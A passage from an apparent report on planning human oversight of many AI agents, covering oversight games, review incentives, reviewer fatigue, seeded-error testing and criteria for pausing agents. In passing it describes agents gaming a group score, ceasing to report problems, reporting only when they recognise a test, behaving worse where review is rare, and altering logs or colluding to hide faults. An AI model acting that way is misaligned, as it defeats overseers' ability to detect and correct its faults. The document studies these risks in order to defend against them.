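Reviewers could also wait for agents to ask. In Overman and Bayati's Oversight Game, the AI and the person choose at the same moment, and the person can change the AI's proposed action only if the AI asks for review and the person decides to oversee. In the main version, both receive the reward

$$R = -\lambda U-c_{\text{ask}}Q-c_{\text{over}}V,$$

where $U$, $Q$ and $V$ equal 1 if the action is unsafe, the AI asks and the person oversees, respectively, and 0 otherwise. In one test, an unsafe action lost 50 points, and asking and overseeing cost 0.1 points each.

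Overman and Bayati prove three main results:

- If one shared function captures how each player gains from changing its own behaviour, and the person doesn't benefit simply from being asked more, an agent that gains by acting alone can't make the person worse off.
- If the players share the reward above and some safe way of playing exists, one of the safe ways uses the least oversight, and neither player can improve on it without risking an unsafe action.
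- If each correction loses at most $\varepsilon$ in task performance, the total loss is at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the weight on the next step relative to the current one.

The first guarantee weakens quickly when the agent has interests of its own. If each player's reward can differ from the shared one by up to $\kappa$ per step, the person could lose up to $4\kappa/(1-\gamma)$. With $\kappa = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, that is 40 points, nearly as many as an unsafe action loses.

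In their larger experiment, Overman and Bayati trained two 30-billion-parameter language models on simulated tool-use tasks, one to act as the agent and the other to act as the person. On tasks held back from training, the agent asked at 99.4% of risky steps and 3.9% of safe ones. If each of the 48 agents made ten decisions a day, one of them risky, these rates would produce about 65 requests a day. At ten minutes per request, a person would need nearly 11 hours to answer them, compared with 80 hours to check every decision. Real reviewers might respond less consistently than the trained model.

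The agent may also know about a danger that the person can't see. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, gives the example of a warehouse robot that proposes to grab an item quickly from a high shelf. The robot can tell whether the shelf is about to collapse. The human operator can't, but she knows how much she values speed and safety. In the example, a safe grab is worth 430 points to her and a dangerous one loses 840. She thinks there is a 30% chance of danger, so the grab seems worth

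$$0.7\times430-0.3\times840 = 49.$$

A request deducts 100 points, and overseeing deducts none. If the operator ignores what a request might mean, she expects to gain from the grab and lets it go ahead. The robot expects this, so it doesn't ask, and the shelf collapses. The operator would oversee only if she believed the chance of danger was above 34%.

A request becomes credible if both sides understand that the robot asks only when it sees danger. The operator then stops the grab regardless of what she believed before. The robot doesn't know whether she is someone who would want to stop it, but asking is worthwhile if the chance that she is exceeds $100/840$, or about 12%. If that chance is 50%, this arrangement gains an average of 96 points.

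Without that understanding, the operator can learn from accidents, or the robot can keep asking until she believes it. Tong shows that continuing to ask beats never asking if the chance that she would want to stop the grab exceeds the original threshold divided by $\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the threshold rises from 12% to 13%.

False alarms make a request less informative. Suppose an agent always asks when there is danger and also asks in a share $x$ of safe cases. With Tong's payoffs and a 5% chance of danger, a request raises the operator's estimate above 34% only if $x$ is below about 10%. If $x$ is higher, a request gives her no reason to act. Even at that limit, with one possible request per agent per day, the 48 agents would ask about seven times a day. At an hour each, these requests would take more than half of the review budget.

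### Why a group score can discourage asking

Both games include the harm in the agent's reward, but a group score includes only the harm that the grader notices. Suppose an agent knows that its work contains a dangerous fault. If it asks for review, it loses 1 point, and the reviewer will stop the work, which loses the group 4 points. If it stays silent, the grader may notice the fault and deduct 20 points.

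| Chance that the grader notices | Change in expected group score from asking | Agent's net gain under a shared reward | Agent's net gain under an equal division among eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −2 | −3 | −1.25 |
| 40% | +4 | +3 | −0.5 |

At 10%, asking lowers the group score, so neither reward encourages it. At 40%, only the shared reward encourages asking. The agent may also hope that a teammate will ask. The decline in reporting among Avalon-M1's agents is consistent with this problem but may have had other causes.

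The overseer can separate the reward for asking for review from the group score. Suppose an agent loses 1 point whenever it asks, then gains 5 if a reviewer confirms the danger or loses 1 more if there is none. The agent benefits from asking only if it thinks the chance of danger is above one-third. That is close to the operator's threshold in Tong's example, so she would have reason to take such requests seriously. However, the reward might also teach agents to create faults and then report them.

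### Checking the AI reviewers

An overseer who relies on AI reviewers has to spend some human hours checking them. Suppose the AI reviewers cover four of the six groups, or 32 agents, and 10% of all agents' work is faulty. They flag 80% of the faulty work and 10% of the sound work. Of the work they pass, 2.4% is faulty. People need about 5.4 hours a day to review the flagged work, which leaves the overseer about 6.6 hours to divide between the passed work and the 16 agents with no AI review.

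Reviewing the 16 agents catches more faults per hour, but the overseer knows this only if the AI reviewers' error rate is known. A cautious rule is to keep checking randomly chosen work that they passed until

$$U\,L < u.$$

Here $U$ is a 95% upper bound on the share of these checks that find a fault, $L$ is the harm from a missed fault, and $u$ is the harm that people would remove by spending the hour on agents' work instead. For rare faults, this gives the required number of one-hour checks as

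$$n = \frac{k_x L}{u},$$

where $k_x$ depends on the number of faults found, $x$. If every fault does 50 points of harm, an hour spent on the 16 agents removes 5 points on average, so $L/u = 10$. The table spreads the checks over 20 working days.

| Faults found in passed work | $k_x$ | Checks needed | Hours per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 30 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 4.7 | 48 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 63 | 3.1 |
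| 3 | 7.8 | 78 | 3.9 |

The overseer would start with 1.5 hours a day and add more whenever a check found a fault. With a true fault rate of 2.4%, 48 checks would find about one fault, so a typical month would need around 2.4 hours a day. The other 4.2 hours would go to the 16 agents. Doubling the harm of a missed fault doubles the number of checks in every row. The 95% bound is approximate because the results influence when checking stops.

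People may find this job unnatural. In workshops for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), most participants overseeing an AI grader began by regrading all the tests themselves. They realised this was unworkable and proposed checking selected cases, such as tests with zero or full marks. That may be a good way to find errors, but the rule requires random checks.

If checks keep finding faults at a rate above $u/L$ (10% in this example), the passed work is no safer than work without AI review. The overseer should then review that work as if the AI reviewers had never seen it. A new version of the AI reviewers may make different mistakes, so the overseer should restart the count of checks from zero.

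## Keeping reviewers effective and testing the plan

The plans so far treat every review hour as equally useful, however many reviews came before it. In practice reviewers get tired, and an extra review can then lower the total number of faults they catch. Suppose three people share the running example's 12 hours, so each reviews four agents a day. Let $d(n)$ be the share of faults that a reviewer catches when reviewing $n$ agents a day. If all the agents are equally likely to have made a fault, one more review lowers the total when

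$$(n+1)\,d(n+1) < n\,d(n).$$

Adding a fifth daily review to a reviewer's usual four reduces the number of faults they catch if it lowers their catch rate across all five by more than a fifth. Suppose 10% of work is faulty and a team of three reviewers goes from 12 reviews a day to 15. If their catch rate falls from 90% to 70%, the team catches 1.05 faults a day instead of 1.08.

### Fatigue and disagreement

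Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models this for a coding agent that proposes actions such as deleting files or deploying software. An automated guard either lets an action run or sends it to a person. If the action is dangerous, the person stops it with probability

$$r(\ell) = \max\bigl(0.2,\; 1-0.02\,\max(0,\,\ell-C)\bigr),$$

where $\ell$ is the action's place in the person's queue and $C$ is the person's capacity. The reviewer is perfect up to $C$ actions, then loses two percentage points with each further action until only 20% of dangerous actions get stopped. The table shows the share of dangerous actions that get through, either because the guard allowed them or because the tired reviewer did.

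| Capacity $C$ | Best share of actions to send to the reviewer | Danger that gets through at that share | Danger that gets through if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In this model, extra reviews do harm by tiring the reviewer before a dangerous action arrives. Suppose a reviewer with a capacity of 25 checks 25 risky actions, five of them dangerous, and stops all five. The overseer then adds 50 routine actions, 1% of them dangerous. The reviewer now stops only about 3.7 dangerous actions on average if all 75 come in random order, but about 5.3 if the risky ones come first. An overseer can sort finished logs by risk, but an agent waiting for permission to act needs an answer when it asks.

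Turan says these results come from modelling, not from studies of people. The decline follows from the assumption that reviewers tire, and no one fitted the formula to real reviewers. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026), an earlier source of the idea, compares its fatigue curve with clinical data, but it too tests its method on simulated reviewers. It warns that fatigue varies between people and tasks, so an overseer can't reuse someone else's value of $C$.

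Reviewers may also disagree about what counts as a fault. Turan had three reviewers label the same 125 actions as safe, needing approval or forbidden. Their agreement was 0.52 on Fleiss' kappa, which is

$$\kappa = \frac{P-P_e}{1-P_e},$$

where $P$ is the observed rate of agreement and $P_e$ is the rate expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The three reviewers were language models with instructions to be cautious, pragmatic or strict about compliance, so the figure is only a stand-in for disagreement among people.

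The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe and the cautious one 45. An overseer who replaced the first with the second would see problem actions rise from 38 to 80 without any change in the agents. Reviewers therefore need a written standard, and each group's results should come from a similar mix of reviewers over time.

### Why rare faults make careful review harder to sustain

Even a rested reviewer may have little reason to read carefully. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon showed theoretically that motivating people to look for AI failures costs more as those failures become rarer. They call this the human–AI contracting paradox, and Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises the result.

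Suppose careful review takes effort worth 1 point to the reviewer and catches 80% of faults. The reviewer earns a bonus $R$ whenever the released work is correct. A reviewer who approves everything unread still earns the bonus unless the AI made a mistake, which happens with probability $p$. Careful reading is worthwhile only if

$$0.8\,p\,R \ge 1.$$

The bonus must be at least 12.5 points if 10% of the work is faulty and 125 points if 1% is. The reviewer collects it for nearly every piece of work, so the organisation's average payment also rises about tenfold.

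Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove a more general version. If pay depends linearly on accuracy and reviewers are risk-neutral, average pay has to grow at least in proportion to $1/p$. More complicated rules may slow the growth, but any rule that rewards accuracy alone, including random spot checks and payments for agreeing with other reviewers, eventually requires unlimited pay.

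Their solution is to add *seeded errors*, known faults that the overseer places in the review queue. If 5% of reviews contain one and the reviewer earns 25 points for each one found, careful reading earns an average of $0.05 \times 0.8 \times 25 = 1$ point per review. That covers the effort however rare the AI's own faults are. In simulations by Yin and colleagues, combining these bonuses with better selection of items to label reduced the budget needed for a given precision by about 80% on survey data and 70% on protein data. The simulated reviewers responded to pay exactly as the theory assumes, but real reviewers may not.

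Many reviewers earn a salary and no bonus. They may take pride in their work, but Wharton warns against relying on professional norms alone. It also advises preferring AI whose weaknesses people can predict. If 1% of the work is faulty but every fault falls in a known tenth of it, then 10% of the work in that tenth is faulty. The reviewer can concentrate there, and the 12.5-point bonus is then enough.

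Passi and Singh, in *The Oversight Fallacy*, studied scientists who use agents in a computational biology laboratory. They too conclude that reliable agents can be harder to oversee, because people grow complacent. They recommend making people responsible for oversight only if they also get the time, training, authority and expertise to do it.

### What happened when output doubled

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, and colleagues normally review it before it is merged.

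By April 2026, pull requests per developer had risen to 2.09 times their early 2025 level. The number of developers also grew, so total pull requests rose 3.1-fold. The number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so the load per reviewer doubled.

| Share of pull requests | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
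| Automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Reviewers kept reading. By these figures, the number of pull requests with a written human comment rose by about two-thirds, roughly in line with the number of reviewers, while the number without one quadrupled. The typical reviewer wrote comments on about three pull requests a month throughout, but their silent approvals roughly doubled. This would fit a fixed capacity for close reading, with any pull requests beyond it getting a quick approval or no human review.

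Quality didn't visibly collapse. Developers later reversed about the same proportion of changes as before, and the share they merged fell only slightly. He and colleagues caution that reversals miss many defects, security incidents and maintenance problems. Because developers chose when to adopt AI, not all of the doubling is due to it. The preferred estimate of AI's own effect is a 1.46-fold increase. The study covers a single company with unlimited AI budgets. That company measured success by merged pull requests, and the count would have been just as high if nobody had read them.

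Public code shows a similar pattern. Bodkin and colleagues examined AI-related repositories from 224 organisations. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI use, but fewer than 30% of those from developers who run fleets of agents. The rate for these same developers was about 50% in early 2024, so their work already got less review before agents were common. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that most AI-generated pull requests on GitHub get no review, and that AI agents do most of the reviews that do take place. A count of reviews can therefore greatly overstate how much people have checked.

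### Testing an allocation

Before relying on a plan, an overseer can measure how well the reviewers carry it out. The first step is to set a daily load limit for each reviewer. This first limit has to be a judgement, because finding where $n\,d(n)$ stops rising would mean testing different numbers of reviews per day, and reliably telling a catch rate of 90% from one of 72% takes about 71 seeded errors at each load. In the running example, the limit might be four one-hour reviews per person. More work than that requires another reviewer or fewer agents.

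The overseer then seeds errors at a known rate. Twelve reviews a day for four five-day weeks makes 240 reviews, so seeding one in six gives 40 errors. If the overseer inserts each error into a copy of a real agent's log, the reviewer still spends the hour on that agent's work. The errors should cover all six groups, several kinds of fault, and both early and late reviews. Reviewers should know that seeding happens but not which reviews contain seeded errors. The overseer has to keep the seeded errors out of released work, the estimates of agents' quality, and the agents' rewards.

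Suppose reviewers catch 30 of the 40. The estimated detection rate is $\hat d = 30/40 = 75\%$. With $m = 40$ errors and $z = 1.96$, Wilson's formula gives a 95% interval of

$$\frac{\hat d+\dfrac{z^2}{2m} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat d(1-\hat d)}{m}+\dfrac{z^2}{4m^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{m}} = \frac{0.798 \pm 0.143}{1.096},$$

or about 60% to 86%. If the reviewers also found 18 real faults, the reviewed work probably contained about $18/0.75 = 24$. Using the ends of the interval gives 21 to 30, and chance variation in the 18 widens the range further. Halving the interval's width would take about 160 seeded errors.

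Forty errors are too few for finer comparisons. If reviewers caught 17 of 20 in their first two reviews of the day and 13 of 20 in their last two, the difference might be due to fatigue, but it could easily be chance. The overseer should keep pooling results over several months before using them to change the load limit.

The next step is to compare the new plan with equal division of the same 12 hours. The comparison can follow Chatrath and colleagues, who choose an oversight policy on one set of cases, freeze it, and then test it on different cases. Without the freeze, a plan that happened to suit last month's faults would look better than it is. An overseer could freeze the new plan and randomly assign each coming day to it or to two reviews per group, keeping the same reviewers, load limit and seeding rate.

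The trial may take a long time. With perfect reviewers and the fault rates and harms used earlier, the plan for removing harm removes an expected 104 points a day, compared with 54 for equal division. But most of that harm comes from rare, serious faults in group 1, so the daily totals vary greatly. An 80% chance of detecting the difference would require about 63 working days under each plan.

If reviewers examine all 48 agents' work on some days, the overseer can replay those records to calculate what each plan would have caught. In this example, that takes about 27 fully reviewed days, or 1,300 hours, compared with 1,500 for the daily trial. The saving is small, but the overseer can use the same records to test any number of plans. Chatrath and colleagues note that replay is valid only if review doesn't change what the agent does next. Replay therefore suits plans that accept or reject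 finished work, but it can't test audits meant to change behaviour.

Finally, a second person repeats a random sample of the reviews without seeing the first verdict. Repeating one in ten of the 240 takes 24 hours, or two days' budget. If 10% of the work is faulty, those 24 reviews would contain only two or three real faults, too few to estimate how often reviewers catch them. The repeat reviews are more useful for revealing disagreements, false accusations and kinds of fault that nobody thought to seed. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) also considers checking whether annotators agree with their own earlier judgments. This check needs no expert, but it can't reveal a fault that the same person overlooks both times.

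### Why seeded errors differ from real ones

A 75% catch rate on seeded errors could be well above or below the rate on real ones. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with a coding agent. Its code was sometimes correct, sometimes had a defect that set off a visible failure, and sometimes had a silent defect that passed the available checks. Participants readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while feeling confident. Some ran only generic checks, and others misread evidence of the defect. An overseer who seeds mostly obvious faults will therefore overestimate how well reviewers catch real errors.

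Seeding can also make reviewers more careful. If 10% of real work is faulty and one reviewed item in six has a seeded error, a quarter of the items reviewed are faulty. Reviewers who notice this may search harder. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested a related effect on an AI reviewer, which checked more figures in a draft when its instructions stated a higher error rate. People might respond differently. If the extra care lasts only as long as the seeding, the overseer should keep seeding at the same rate after the trial or expect detection to fall.

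In the same experiment, the AI reviewer caught 32% of seeded errors with one lookup, 48% with three and all of them with nine. Each faulty draft had one wrong figure, and nine lookups covered every place it could be. A reviewer reading agents' logs has no complete list of places to look.

Seeded errors can also be harder to catch than real ones. A real error may leave clues in the log, such as a failed command or a teammate's message about a possible problem. An error the overseer inserts afterwards may have none of these, especially if the overseer tries to make it subtle.

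Yin and colleagues suggest seeding errors either by altering an AI's output or by reusing past mistakes. Altering output is easy, but the result may not resemble the AI's natural mistakes. Past mistakes are realistic, but reusing them requires a stock of mistakes that someone has already found, which probably underrepresents those that are hardest to detect. Using both methods and reporting the catch rate for each kind of fault would give the overseer more information than a single overall rate.

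### Signs that the plan is failing

Between formal tests, the overseer should investigate when any of four patterns appears. Each pattern also has harmless explanations, so the overseer should start with a way to distinguish those from real problems.

| Sign | Possible problem | Harmless explanation | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group scores rise, but random reviews find as many faults as before | Agents are exploiting the grader | The improvement is in something reviewers don't check | Stop using the score to clear groups, and have reviewers compare highly scored work with the logs |
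| Agents report fewer problems | Agents have stopped reporting | There are fewer problems | Give agents a harmless test problem that they should report, and count the reports |
| Reviewers approve work faster | Reviewers are tired or have stopped reading | The work is easier or the reviewers have better tools | Compare detection of seeded errors in fast and slow reviews, and lower the load limit if the fast ones are worse |
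| Faults cluster in rarely reviewed groups | Agents behave worse where review is unlikely, or old faults have built up there | Chance | Add random reviews in those groups before changing the whole plan |

Reporting dropped among Avalon-M1's agents, even though many still recognised that they could report. When agents report nothing, reviewers should therefore test whether they would report a problem. The test problem should look like ordinary work, because an agent that recognises tests may report problems only during them.

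Approval speed is also ambiguous. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that, in open-source projects, AI-assisted changes from developers with little ownership of the code got faster approval and less scrutiny than those from core members. It suggests these developers may have chosen easy tasks. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new display helped people find agents' errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. Neither speed nor confidence can replace seeded errors as a measure of how well reviewers detect errors.

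A cluster of faults is weak evidence when it comes from only a few reviews. Suppose reviewers find eight faults in 80 reviews of closely watched groups and two in ten reviews of a neglected one. The fault rates are 10% and 20%, but a group with a true rate of 10% would produce two or more faults in ten reviews about 26% of the time. Doing ten more random reviews of the neglected group is a better response than immediately moving most of the budget to it.

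### Moving hours without abandoning a group

New evidence should change the allocation, but adjusting it fully to each month's results means reacting to chance variation. Waiting for statistical significance can be too slow, because rare, serious faults can take months to show up clearly. A compromise is to move halfway towards the allocation that the latest evidence supports, while keeping some random review in every group.

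Let $H_g$ be group $g$'s current hours per day and $T_g$ the hours that the latest evidence recommends. Every four weeks, the overseer sets

$$H_g^{\text{new}} = \tfrac{1}{2}H_g+\tfrac{1}{2}T_g.$$

If both plans use 12 hours and give every group at least half an hour, the new plan does too. A group at the minimum of half an hour a day gets one random review every second day, so each of its agents has about a 74% chance of at least one review over four weeks.

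Suppose group 1 has 6.5 hours of review, group 4 has 3.5 and the other four have half an hour each. New evidence suggests that group 6's faults now do much more harm and group 4's do less, so the recommended plan swaps those two groups' hours. The table shows the first two revisions if the recommendation stays the same.

| Group | Current hours | After four weeks | After eight weeks | Recommended hours |
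|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| 4 | 3.5 | 2 | 1.25 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 2 | 2.75 | 3.5 |
| 2, 3 and 5 | 0.5 each | 0.5 each | 0.5 each | 0.5 each |

The estimates behind the recommended hours should correct for the detection rate as well as each agent's chance of review. The halfway step is a practical choice, and no study has tested it on teams of agents. A single fault that could do severe damage should override the halfway step. In that case, the overseer should hold the group's work, review all eight agents and then return to the regular schedule.

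### When to slow or stop the agents

Reallocating hours can't make up for too few of them. Azevedo's formula for the minimum amount of review, solved for the number of agents, gives the most that $K$ random reviews a day can cover:

$$N \le \frac{K\,c\,(1-\sigma)}{p_{\min}-\sigma}.$$

In the running example, 84.2% of work is right before review ($\sigma$). If the required share of correct work after review ($p_{\min}$) is 90% and reviewers catch and correct 75% of faults ($c$), 12 reviews can cover 24 agents, not 48. If reviewers catch and correct 60% of faults, the lower end of the interval from the seeding test, 12 reviews can cover only 19 agents.

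The overseer could therefore run three groups instead of six, or only two to be cautious. Better targeting might allow more. The overseer could also keep all six groups working and hold back unchecked work, but if reviews take 14 hours a day and only 12 are available, the queue grows by ten hours every working week. The overseer would eventually have to slow the agents or lower the standard.

Organisations under pressure often let their review standards fall instead. The company that He and colleagues studied kept up by letting more changes skip human review. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, report that Anthropic's AI monitors flag about 100,000 records of agent activity a week and that people review about 50 of them. They warn that overwhelmed reviewers either approve work without examining it properly or pass the review to more AI agents.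 Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, likewise say that such systems can fail when oversight becomes overloaded faster than people can intervene.

Slowing a group down is enough when faults are tolerable and people can repair them later. The overseer should stop a group if one missed fault could do irreversible harm and reviewers can't examine all of its work before release. Suppose two of the three reviewers are ill, leaving four hours for the eight agents in group 1 that write payment software. The overseer should stop at least four of them, and use the four hours to review the others only if those agents can work without relying on unreviewed code. The overseer should also stop the group if reviewers find agents altering logs or working together to hide faults, because the detection rate from seeded errors no longer applies to work that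 agents are concealing.

Passi and Singh emphasise that stopping agents requires authority as well as evidence. If reviewers have to ask a manager whose targets depend on the agents' output, the decision may come too late. The overseer can agree on limits in advance and let any reviewer pause a group that crosses them. Work can resume once reviewers have cleared the queue and shown, on a new set of seeded errors, that they can cover the agents being restarted.
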